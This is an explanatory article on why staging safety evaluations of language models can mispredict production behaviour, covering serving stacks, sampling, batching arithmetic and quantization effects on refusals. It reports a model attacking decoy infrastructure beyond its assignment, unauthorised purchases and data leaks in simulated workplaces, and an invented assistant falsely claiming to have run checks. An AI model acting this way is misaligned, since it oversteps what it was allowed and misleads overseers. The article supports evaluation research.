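# Do safety evaluations run in staging predict how a language model behaves in production?

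## How a model is served, and where a test setup can differ

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights. Before releasing a new snapshot, developers run safety evaluations, which are sets of prompts or simulated tasks that check whether the model gives dangerous help, deceives its user or oversteps its permissions. Outside evaluators, including government institutes, run their own.

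These tests usually take place in a staging environment, which is any setup outside production, such as a developer's research cluster or an evaluator's own servers. The production environment is the complete system that answers real users, including its hardware, software, prompts, routing and safeguards. Safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks a request. Even when both environments use the same weights, almost everything around the weights can differ.

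Software engineers have long faced this problem. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large online services, says testing misses defects because the test environment is not identical to production and because the tests do not cover every situation that users create. Both reasons apply to language models. It is harder to say how much they matter for safety, because most of the direct evidence comes from small open models and from developers studying their own systems.

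### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to find out why a nightly backup fails and fix it. The serving stack is everything between that request and the assistant's reply.

The request first reaches a router, software that picks a model and a group of servers. Routing can depend on earlier requests. Anthropic serves its Claude models from several kinds of hardware, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that its routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has answered one request, the follow-ups will probably go to the same server. Some operators also route for safety, sending risky-looking requests to whichever model handles them best. *False Floors* (2026) tested safety routers on attack benchmarks, holding back whole categories of attack to imitate requests unlike those used for tuning, and found little gain over always using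 one well-chosen model. A staging test can skip the router by naming one snapshot and opening a fresh conversation for each test item. This gives cleaner measurements, but many users' requests never take that path.

Next, the stack adds text that the user did not write. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. A harness is the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory and tools. In the backup example, the harness lets the model read log files and run commands. Staging tests often leave out part of the system prompt or harness on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports deception tests run without the standard developer prompt used in OpenAI's own products. It also reports a simulation of coding work that used the full production harness.

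The same document shows how much one set of instructions can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave its models deliberately ambiguous tasks in simulated workplaces and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It tested them with and without the confirmation policy, a text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user and that is on by default for users. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra did so in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it, although its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5% against 4.3%). An evaluator who tested Astra without the policy therefore could not have used Sol's results to correct for its absence, because the policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. These are safety outcomes,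 but they come from adversarial tests that OpenAI built and ran itself.

An input filter then inspects the request. The filter is usually built around a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, here roughly "let through" and "stop". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A bare test prompt contains far less that could trigger such a filter than a long working session does.

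What happens to a flagged request depends on whether it came through Anthropic's apps or its API, the interface for other programs. In the apps, a request that the cyber classifier flags goes by default to an older model, Opus 4.8, which may answer it. Through the API, no second model is used unless the customer has configured one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns a normal response that gives a refusal as the stop reason. An evaluation that doesn't check the stop reason can mistake a blocked request for a failure by the model. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refusal of this kind typically scores zero, just like a genuine failure at the task. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a zero looks reassuring, but it may mean only that a filter blocked the request. The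 software can retry on a second model, but only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, it ignores the setting and prints a warning.

If the filter lets the request through, the server puts it in a batch, a group of several users' requests processed together on the same hardware. This is much more efficient than handling them one by one. The size of the batch changes with the load. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies this varying load as the main reason hosted models give different answers to an identical prompt. A staging server with little traffic will have a narrower range of batch sizes than production, so *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) advises operators to check refusals at the batch setting they use in production.

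The chips now run the tokens through the weights and compute a score for every possible next token. Anthropic computes next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format and spreads each large model over tens of chips or more. Some operators also quantize the weights, storing them at lower precision to save memory and time. A staging cluster may use different chips, numerical precision or compilers, any of which can shift the scores slightly.

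Sampling code uses the scores to choose the next token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the code picks the top one. Many stacks also apply top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic) and drops the rest.

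These settings can determine whether a test detects a failure. Suppose that after some dangerous request, the model has two possible opening tokens at temperature 1: one that begins a refusal, with probability 97%, and one that begins compliance, with probability 3%. A production system that samples at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.99 keeps both tokens, so the model complies 3% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the refusal token's probability rises to about 99.9%, which passes the threshold by itself, so the code drops the other token and the model never complies. The model also never complies at temperature 0, or at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results would record a perfect score on this prompt and miss the 3% failure rate in production.

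An output filter may check a reply while the model is writing it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response midway, and a fallback model then takes over. If the reply is being streamed to the user, the fallback model continues from the partial text; otherwise, the stack discards that text and the fallback model writes a new reply. Two test harnesses that differ only in this setting could record different replies to the same request. Staging tests often omit such filters. OpenAI, for example, runs its disallowed-content benchmarks without system-level safeguards because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its standard before any filter is applied.

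A simple question takes one call to the model, but an agent calls the model again after every command it runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agentic session can involve hundreds of these calls. Small differences add up over that many calls. If a change in the stack alters what the model does in one call out of a thousand, and each call is independent of the others, about a quarter of sessions with 300 calls will be altered at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%).

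A canary release comes between staging and full release, and sends a change to a small share of production traffic. Google describes it as a time-limited trial in which engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service before deciding whether to continue. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and engineers can withdraw the version before most users notice. Anthropic uses canary groups alongside benchmarks and safety evaluations. A canary tests a change on the real serving stack with real inputs, but it works less well for rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 replies will appear once, on average, in a canary of 10,000 replies, and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Because any bad replies go to real users, a canary is also unsuitable as the first test for anything severe.

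### Stress tests and frequency estimates

Safety evaluations serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to stress-test a model by finding out how it behaves in rare situations where failure would be severe. The other is to estimate prevalence, the share of replies in a stated body of traffic that show a given behaviour. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call the two goals "intertwined" and argue that the usual evaluations estimate prevalence poorly.

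A stress test needs hard inputs. In one test, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, choosing tasks that were nearly or wholly impossible to solve honestly. It also placed a decoy in the surrounding infrastructure that offered a forbidden shortcut, and it left out the production safeguards. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. The test showed OpenAI before release that the model will attack infrastructure outside its assignment, but the 55.4% rate can't be used to estimate how many of customers' hacking tasks would lead to such an attack in production.

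No fixed factor converts error rates on hard prompts into error rates on ordinary ones. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts, taken from past conversations in which its models misbehaved, and says that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 5.7% of those about hate. In the ChatGPT traffic they sampled after release, hate violations were more common than violence violations, at 39.0 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies. The test rate was therefore roughly 1,200 times the production rate for violence and roughly 150 times the production rate for hate. A developer who used the test to decide where to assign moderators would have prioritized violence, even though hate violations were more common in production.

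A frequency estimate has the opposite weakness. It needs ordinary inputs in their natural proportions, and these seldom include the dangerous case. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing. If a sample of that size contains no failures, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations could still have up to about 300 catastrophic failures.

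The right staging environment also depends on the purpose of the test. For a stress test, it often makes sense to remove the filters, since a failure of the model itself matters even if a filter would catch it today. For a frequency estimate, the filters have to stay in, because users see only the outputs that get past them. A staging result that is excellent evidence for one purpose can therefore be nearly useless for the other.

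### The serving gap and the input gap

Google's two reasons why tests miss defects translate into simple algebra. Let r(S, D) be the rate of some behaviour on serving stack S when the inputs come from distribution D. If p_S(x) is the probability that stack S shows the behaviour on input x, then r(S, D) is the average of p_S(x) over inputs drawn from D. Write P for the inputs that users send in production and Q for the inputs in the test. A staging evaluation measures r(stage, Q), whereas the quantity of interest is r(prod, P). Subtracting and adding r(stage, P), the rate that the staging stack would show on production inputs, gives:

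r(prod, P) − r(stage, Q) = [r(prod, P) − r(stage, P)] + [r(stage, P) − r(stage, Q)]

The left-hand bracket is the serving gap, which is the difference in behaviour when the same inputs run on different stacks. The right-hand bracket is the input gap, where the stack stays the same and only the inputs change. The identity holds whenever the same grader, with the same instructions, labels the behaviour in all three measurements. Otherwise, one of the gaps will also include a difference between graders.

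Most discussion of why tests fail to predict behaviour concerns the input gap. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that users keep finding prompts no evaluator tried, and proposes that developers test their own understanding by predicting the results of new evaluations before running them. A developer could learn to predict those results very well and still miss the serving gap if every evaluation ran on the same staging stack.

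Measuring the gaps separately requires the middle term, r(stage, P), which means running real user inputs through the staging stack. Most outside evaluators don't have the inputs that developers have, so they can't split the total error even after release. Williams and colleagues split the error for GPT-5.4 in a similar way, using ratios instead of the differences in the identity, and traced the largest errors mainly to the environment. They also note that the two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

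An invented example shows what cancellation looks like. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes claims to have run a check that it never ran. On the staging stack this happens in 20 of every 100,000 replies to short questions and in 220 of every 100,000 replies in long tasks. The test inputs are a year old, and only 10% of them come from long tasks. By release, long tasks make up 35% of the traffic. Production also has an output filter, absent from staging, that catches half of the false claims of either sort. The rates per 100,000 replies are then:

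| | Test inputs (10% long tasks) | Production inputs (35% long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Staging stack | 40 | 90 |
| Production stack | 20 | 45 |

The developer forecasts 40 and observes 45, an error of 5 that most teams would be pleased with. The developer sees only this error, which is the sum of an input gap of 90 − 40 = +50 and a serving gap of 45 − 90 = −45. Each gap is at least nine times as large as the error.

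The table also shows that the size of each gap depends on whether the stack or the inputs are changed first. If the stack is changed first, the serving gap is 20 − 40 = −20 and the input gap is 45 − 20 = +25. The total is +5 in either order. The filter has a larger effect on production inputs than on test inputs because they include more long tasks, which give it more to catch. An evaluator who measures the serving gap on an old test set may therefore understate its size on production inputs, in this example by more than half.

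The forecast is accurate only while the two errors offset each other. If customers complain about wrongly blocked replies and the operator switches the filter off, the rate rises to 90, more than double the forecast, even though the snapshot and users are the same. If the filter stays on and long tasks grow to 60% of the traffic, the rate rises to 70. In both cases, rerunning the original staging test would still give 40.

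## Batching and hardware: how small numerical differences change answers

A model's reply to a prompt can change with the type of chip and the number of other requests that arrive at the same time. Operators don't choose that number, as they do whether to run an output filter or a router. Both factors alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which occasionally causes a refusal flip, where the model changes from refusing to complying, or the reverse, on the same prompt when only the serving conditions change.

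### How batch size changes a sum

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

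A language model computes almost every number by adding up a long list of products. A graphics processor (GPU) runs small programs called kernels that spread this work over many cores. When the batch is large, each core can handle whole sums by itself. A small batch has too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, so the total can differ in its last digits.

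The computation is deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and getting identical bits every time. The result for one request changes only when the rest of its batch changes. Users can't see the server's load, so these changes look random to them.

The order of additions also depends on whether the model read the text or wrote it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) points out that a model that reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 groups its additions differently from one that reads all 150 at once. An evaluator who pastes a stored conversation into a test therefore doesn't reproduce the exact arithmetic of the original, even on identical hardware.

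Different chips use different kernels, and spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two produces different partial sums. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all at temperature 0. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. Each problem is worth more than 3 points because the set is so small. On a larger maths benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, these standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. The experiment measured the quality of answers and didn't test refusals.

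Keeping the hardware constant removes part of the variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results on repeated runs with the same chip model, software, quantization and number of GPUs, although changing the batch size could still alter them. These differences occur on hardware that works as designed, whereas a fault on Google's TPU chips sometimes made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token.

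### From a rounding error to a different reply

Suppose that a model has two plausible opening tokens after a dangerous request, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. Their scores are near 20, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. In this invented example, a change of batch moves each score by a single rounding step:

| | Refusal score | Compliance score | Reply at temperature 0 | Chance of refusal at temperature 1 |
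|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request processed alone | 20.125 | 20.000 | Refuses | 53.1% |
| Request in a batch of 16 | 20.000 | 20.125 | Complies | 46.9% |

At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the reply reverses, while at temperature 1 the chance of refusal drops by about 6 percentage points.

If the refusal score starts at 23 instead, the same two steps shrink its lead from 3 to 2.75. The greedy reply is still a refusal, but at temperature 1 the chance of compliance rises from 4.7% to 6.0%. A greedy reply flips only if the change in the lead is larger than the original lead. Experiments in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) support this account. Whether a token changed depended mainly on the top token's lead over the runner-up, relative to the size of the disturbance. The amount of error accumulated in the model's earlier layers did not distinguish the tokens that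 changed from those that didn't.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a near-tie. In one configuration, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first two probabilities correspond to a score difference of 0.125, so one rounding step in one score would be enough to produce the near-tie.

One changed token can then alter everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then repeated them under load. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they diverged, they rarely matched again for more than a few tokens. Replies from larger models can diverge too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different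 replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Most such changes are harmless. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave 3,380 benchmark questions to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, then sent them again in a different order. The text of the answer changed for 29% of the questions, but only 1.72% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, and overall accuracy barely changed. Correctness changed for about 6% of long maths derivations and less than 0.5% of multiple-choice knowledge questions, presumably because each extra token is another chance to diverge.

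A refusal usually shows in the first few words of a reply, so small numerical differences have little chance to build up and change it. A model that reasons at length before deciding whether to refuse might be more affected, but this is a guess, because the main study of refusals under batching used small models that answer directly.

### What happens to refusals

That study is *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, by independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar. It combines four experiments, labelled A to D, all of which use greedy decoding.

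Study A changed the batch size and other serving conditions for three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It covered 31,410 rows, where a row is one prompt under two or more conditions. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that invite biased answers, while the capability prompts tested skills such as knowledge and reasoning. Automated scoring found that the label changed on 0.51% of safety rows and 0.14% of capability rows. A human reviewer read 63 of the rows flagged as changed and found that only 17 showed genuine changes in behaviour. In the others, the scoring software had misread things like a reworded refusal. Kadadekar puts the corrected safety rate at about 0.16%, which is close to the uncorrected capability rate. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from refusals being harder to score automatically than multiple-choice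 answers.

Study B looked for the same pattern in 15 models and 127,224 records and did not find it. Labels changed on safety prompts 0.94 times as often as on capability prompts. Flip rates on safety prompts ranged from 0 to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not explain the differences. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all under batching (a correlation of 0.91), and Kadadekar recommends measuring this as a screening test that takes little compute. However, Study B relied on automated pattern matching. A model that rewords its refusals more often would also cause more scoring errors, and that alone could produce part of the correlation.

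Study C tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It kept the batch size at 8, varied the neighbouring requests, and found no overall effect. However, it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is about 29 times the corrected rate from Study A, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. The result therefore rules out a large effect but is very weak evidence against a small one.

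The flips went mostly in opposite directions in the two studies. In Study C, 28 of 31 went from refusal to compliance. In Study B, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. If batching pushed models towards unsafe answers in general, Study B should have shown it, since it had far more flips and more models. The 31 flips in Study C were also pooled from three conditions. If the same few prompts flipped in all three, there are far fewer than 31 independent observations, and a handful of borderline prompts could explain the imbalance. The direction probably depends on the model and the prompts, so an operator can't assume that the flips will be towards safer answers.

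In Study D, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 rows that had flipped in Study A. He ran them on one type of GPU, first with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and then with kernels that keep the order of additions fixed. With the standard version, 22 of the 55 rows flipped again, all on safety prompts. With the fixed-order kernels, none flipped and the text of every reply stayed the same. This is good evidence that the arithmetic caused these flips. The 40% rate doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar selected these rows for having flipped before. The other 33 rows did not flip again, and 7 of the 22 that did went in the opposite direction to the first time, so a list of "fragile prompts" drawn up on one setup may be of little use on another.

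All four studies have one author, and the correction to 0.16% depends on one reviewer's judgement. Every model was open, and the paper's appendix puts them all in the class of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to very large models, to production clusters that split a model over many chips, or to random sampling. Commercial chatbots typically involve all three. There seems to be no published replication that measures refusals on a larger model. The nearest evidence is about quality. Xin and colleagues report that changing only the load on a standard server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

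### Why a single flip means little

At temperature 0, a flip looks like a defect, because the same prompt ought to get the same reply. Most production systems sample at a higher temperature, where different replies to the same prompt are normal. If a model complies with a request with probability *p*, two independent replies from the same server will differ in whether they comply with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 3%, that is 5.8%. An evaluator who sends 1,000 such prompts twice should expect about 30 compliant replies each time and about 58 flips between the two runs, even if the serving stack has not changed.

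Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation on 876 harmful prompts and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran each prompt five times at each temperature, with a different random seed each time, and used a judge model to label the replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling by the judge model. These percentages are much higher than Kadadekar's partly because five runs and three labels give more opportunities to disagree, so the difference doesn't show that larger models are less stable.

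Instability varied by topic in Larsen's analysis, where 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the two-score example. When training has taught a model to refuse a request firmly, the refusal token scores far above the alternative, and rounding errors are too small to change the answer.

For a production system, then, the useful quantity is the average probability of compliance over many prompts, the r(S, D) of the previous section. Batching matters to the extent that it changes that average. If it raises the probability on some prompts and lowers it on others, individual replies will change while the overall rate stays the same. In Study B, most of the 240 flips on safety prompts cancelled out, leaving a net shift of 78 replies towards refusal. This suggests that batching contributes little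 to the serving gap in overall refusal rates, at least for small models.

Batching doesn't much help someone seeking a dangerous answer either. At a 3% compliance rate, sending the same request 23 times gives about a 50% chance of getting at least one such answer, whatever the server load. Evaluators who rely on a single reply per prompt are easier to mislead. Larsen found that, for one Llama model, a single reply at temperature 1 matched the majority label only 90.3% of the time, and recommends taking more samples per prompt as the temperature rises.

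### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, the lab used a single kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder, because long conversations are slow unless the kernel splits the work. A standard kernel varies the number of parts with the load, so it might split 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 at one moment and two parts of 500 at another. The lab instead kept the size of the parts constant. With parts of 256, 1,000 entries always become three full parts and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

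Serving software took up the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support in SGLang, another program for serving models, within two weeks. In vLLM, batch invariance is an optional mode for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, according to the project's documentation, *Batch Invariance*. The main obstacle to running it in production is speed, and measurements of the cost vary enormously:

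| Measured by | System | Batch-invariant mode compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B in vLLM, one GPU | 42 seconds against 26 for 1,000 short replies (55 before the lab improved the attention kernel) |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests | 415 tokens per second against 931 |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency in SGLang, 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM |
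| Rane | Qwen3 4B in vLLM, one consumer GPU | About 4% slower |

These figures measure different things, because a system's latency for each user and its total output don't have to change together. Rane also shared the GPU with other jobs and calls the speed figures only indicative. Still, the size of the system probably explains part of the spread. The batch-invariant modes use a slower method for some steps, including combining partial sums from several GPUs, which a small model on one GPU never has to do. If so, the large systems that serve most users would slow down by more than Rane's 4%.

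Newer designs try to avoid this slowdown. Gond and colleagues measured their 56% drop in throughput when only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, because the slow kernels applied to the entire batch. Their own system generates tokens with the fast kernels, then rechecks them in fixed-size groups and redoes any that don't match. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatability. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers vary because software switches between kernels as the load changes. Fixing those choices in advance brought latency down to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to have built batch-invariant kernels for its own training and serving "with minimal performance overhead". If other systems can keep the slowdown this small, speed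 will no longer be much of a reason to leave the mode off.

If staging and production both run batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and software, batching does not make their answers differ. If only staging uses these kernels, the test is perfectly repeatable but records just one of the replies that production might give. At temperature 0, every rerun could return the same refusal even if production sometimes complies. The kernels also don't remove numerical differences between chips or software versions.

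Batch-invariant kernels are most useful for finding out what a planned change does. Rane tested seven speed features that should leave greedy output unchanged, such as reusing stored computation for a repeated prompt. With standard kernels, each appeared to flip between 1.47% and 1.78% of graded answers, about as many as reordering the requests did. With batch-invariant kernels, none of the seven changed any tokens. Storing numbers at lower precision still flipped more than 3% of answers with these kernels, so those flips came from the lost precision and not from batching.

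## Compressed models and the same model at different hosts

Batching changes the rounding from one request to the next, and in the small models tested so far, most of the resulting flips cancelled out. Quantization rounds the weights once, and every later request uses those rounded weights. If the rounding makes a model slightly more likely to help with dangerous requests, it does so for every user. Quantization can therefore create a serving gap in the overall refusal rate even where batching doesn't.

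This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command.

### How quantization rounds a weight

The simplest method divides each weight *w* by a scale *s* and rounds the result to a whole number:

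q = round(w / s)

The file stores *q*, and the software computes an approximate weight, *s* × *q*, when it runs the model. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values of *q*, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

If the largest weight in a group that shares one scale is 0.35, the scale must be at least 0.05, because 0.35 / 0.05 = 7, the largest value *q* can take. A weight of 0.12 in the same group then gives 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, and the restored weight is 0.10. With 8 bits, *q* can go up to 127, so the scale shrinks to about 0.0028 and the restored weight is about 0.121.

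A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 1.4, the 4-bit scale would have to be 0.2, and 0.12 would round to 0.20. Smaller groups limit this error but need more scales. Kaya's main 4-bit format uses groups of 64 weights and takes up 4.5 bits per weight, including the scales and offsets.

GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ are the names users see most often on compressed models. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It comes in a range of precisions, from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (2 to 3 bits), and its mixed formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. AWQ and GPTQ usually produce 4-bit weights and use sample text to choose them. AWQ rescales the weights that handle the largest signals when the model reads the sample, so they lose less precision in rounding.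 GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error so far. Both methods are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on the sample text, but neither checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Quality can hold while refusals fall

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), by the researcher who ran the batching experiments, is the most direct test of whether quality checks reveal lost refusals. Kadadekar measured quality and safety for 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The quality tests included summarising, coding and answering questions. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

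In nine rows, quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth row, a Mistral model at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit, with quality down 2.12 points and refusal down 11. The most extreme case was a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5, so a developer who tested safety only when quality looked suspicious would have released it.

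| Format | Rows | Quality held, refusal fell | Largest change in judged refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows are among the nine. Milder compression in this study, at Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model. Q4_K_M did equally well on this measure, but one of its six rows failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

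The last column comes from a judge model that read the replies, while the count of nine uses a separate score based on matching phrases. By phrase matching, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 13.64 points of refusal at Q3_K_S, but the judge found no change above 8.18 points in any model at that format, which is below the 10-point drop that Kadadekar required for the list. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses appear in both scores. However, Kadadekar ran the GGUF files on llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ files on two other programs, so software differences may explain part of the contrast between formats.

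Kaya's experiments are further evidence that the format alone doesn't explain the loss of refusals. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy of a Llama 3.2 model of the same size complied with jailbreak prompts only 1 point more often than the original, well within the margin of error. The two researchers used different prompts and software, and each made a separate copy.

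### The same amount of rounding can push either way

Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, comparing each compressed copy with its original on the same prompts. In one setting, Kaya started the model's reply to a harmful request with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya, the only human labeller, found a larger increase of 19 points, but with a wide margin of error.

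In the other setting, the models received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop is not clearly an improvement. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either setting.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects, Kaya built versions of the two affected models with artificial errors in place of the real rounding errors. When Kaya shuffled the real errors within their groups or replaced them with random noise, the average change in behaviour was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error also reversed the estimated change in behaviour. The direction of the change therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between copies. This could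 explain why audits of 4-bit models contradict one another.

With 8-bit copies, as with batching, most of the changes in the safety label cancelled out. In the forced-start test, the label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates did not change significantly.

### Why a quality check can't replace a safety check

A quality check catches copies that are broken overall. For example, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost both quality and safety. But the check can miss a copy in which only refusals have changed, because its prompts are ordinary requests that give the model no reason to refuse. Quality scores also average over whole replies, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens.

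Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. Developers also can't correct for this problem by learning how quality and safety usually move together. Kadadekar compared quality and safety measures in 36 pairings, and in every one the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

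Kadadekar proposes a screen for deciding which copies need a full safety test, based on changes in how a model words its refusals. It compares the copy's refusals with the original's on four measures: the share that begin with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. The screen scales each change to between 0 and 1 and adds them up, giving more weight to the measures that correlated best with lost refusals. A total below 0.10 counts as low risk. The screen classified 23 of the 45 compressed rows as low risk and flagged all ten dangerous rows for further testing.

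That success rate is probably too optimistic for new models, because Kadadekar tested the screen on the same 45 rows used to set its weights and cut-off. Refitting the weights with one row left out at a time gave the same result, but the four measures and the cut-off still came from the full set. Even without this problem, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The screen also saves little work, because it needs a batch of the model's refusals. An operator who has those has already sent the model harmful prompts and could count the refusals directly.

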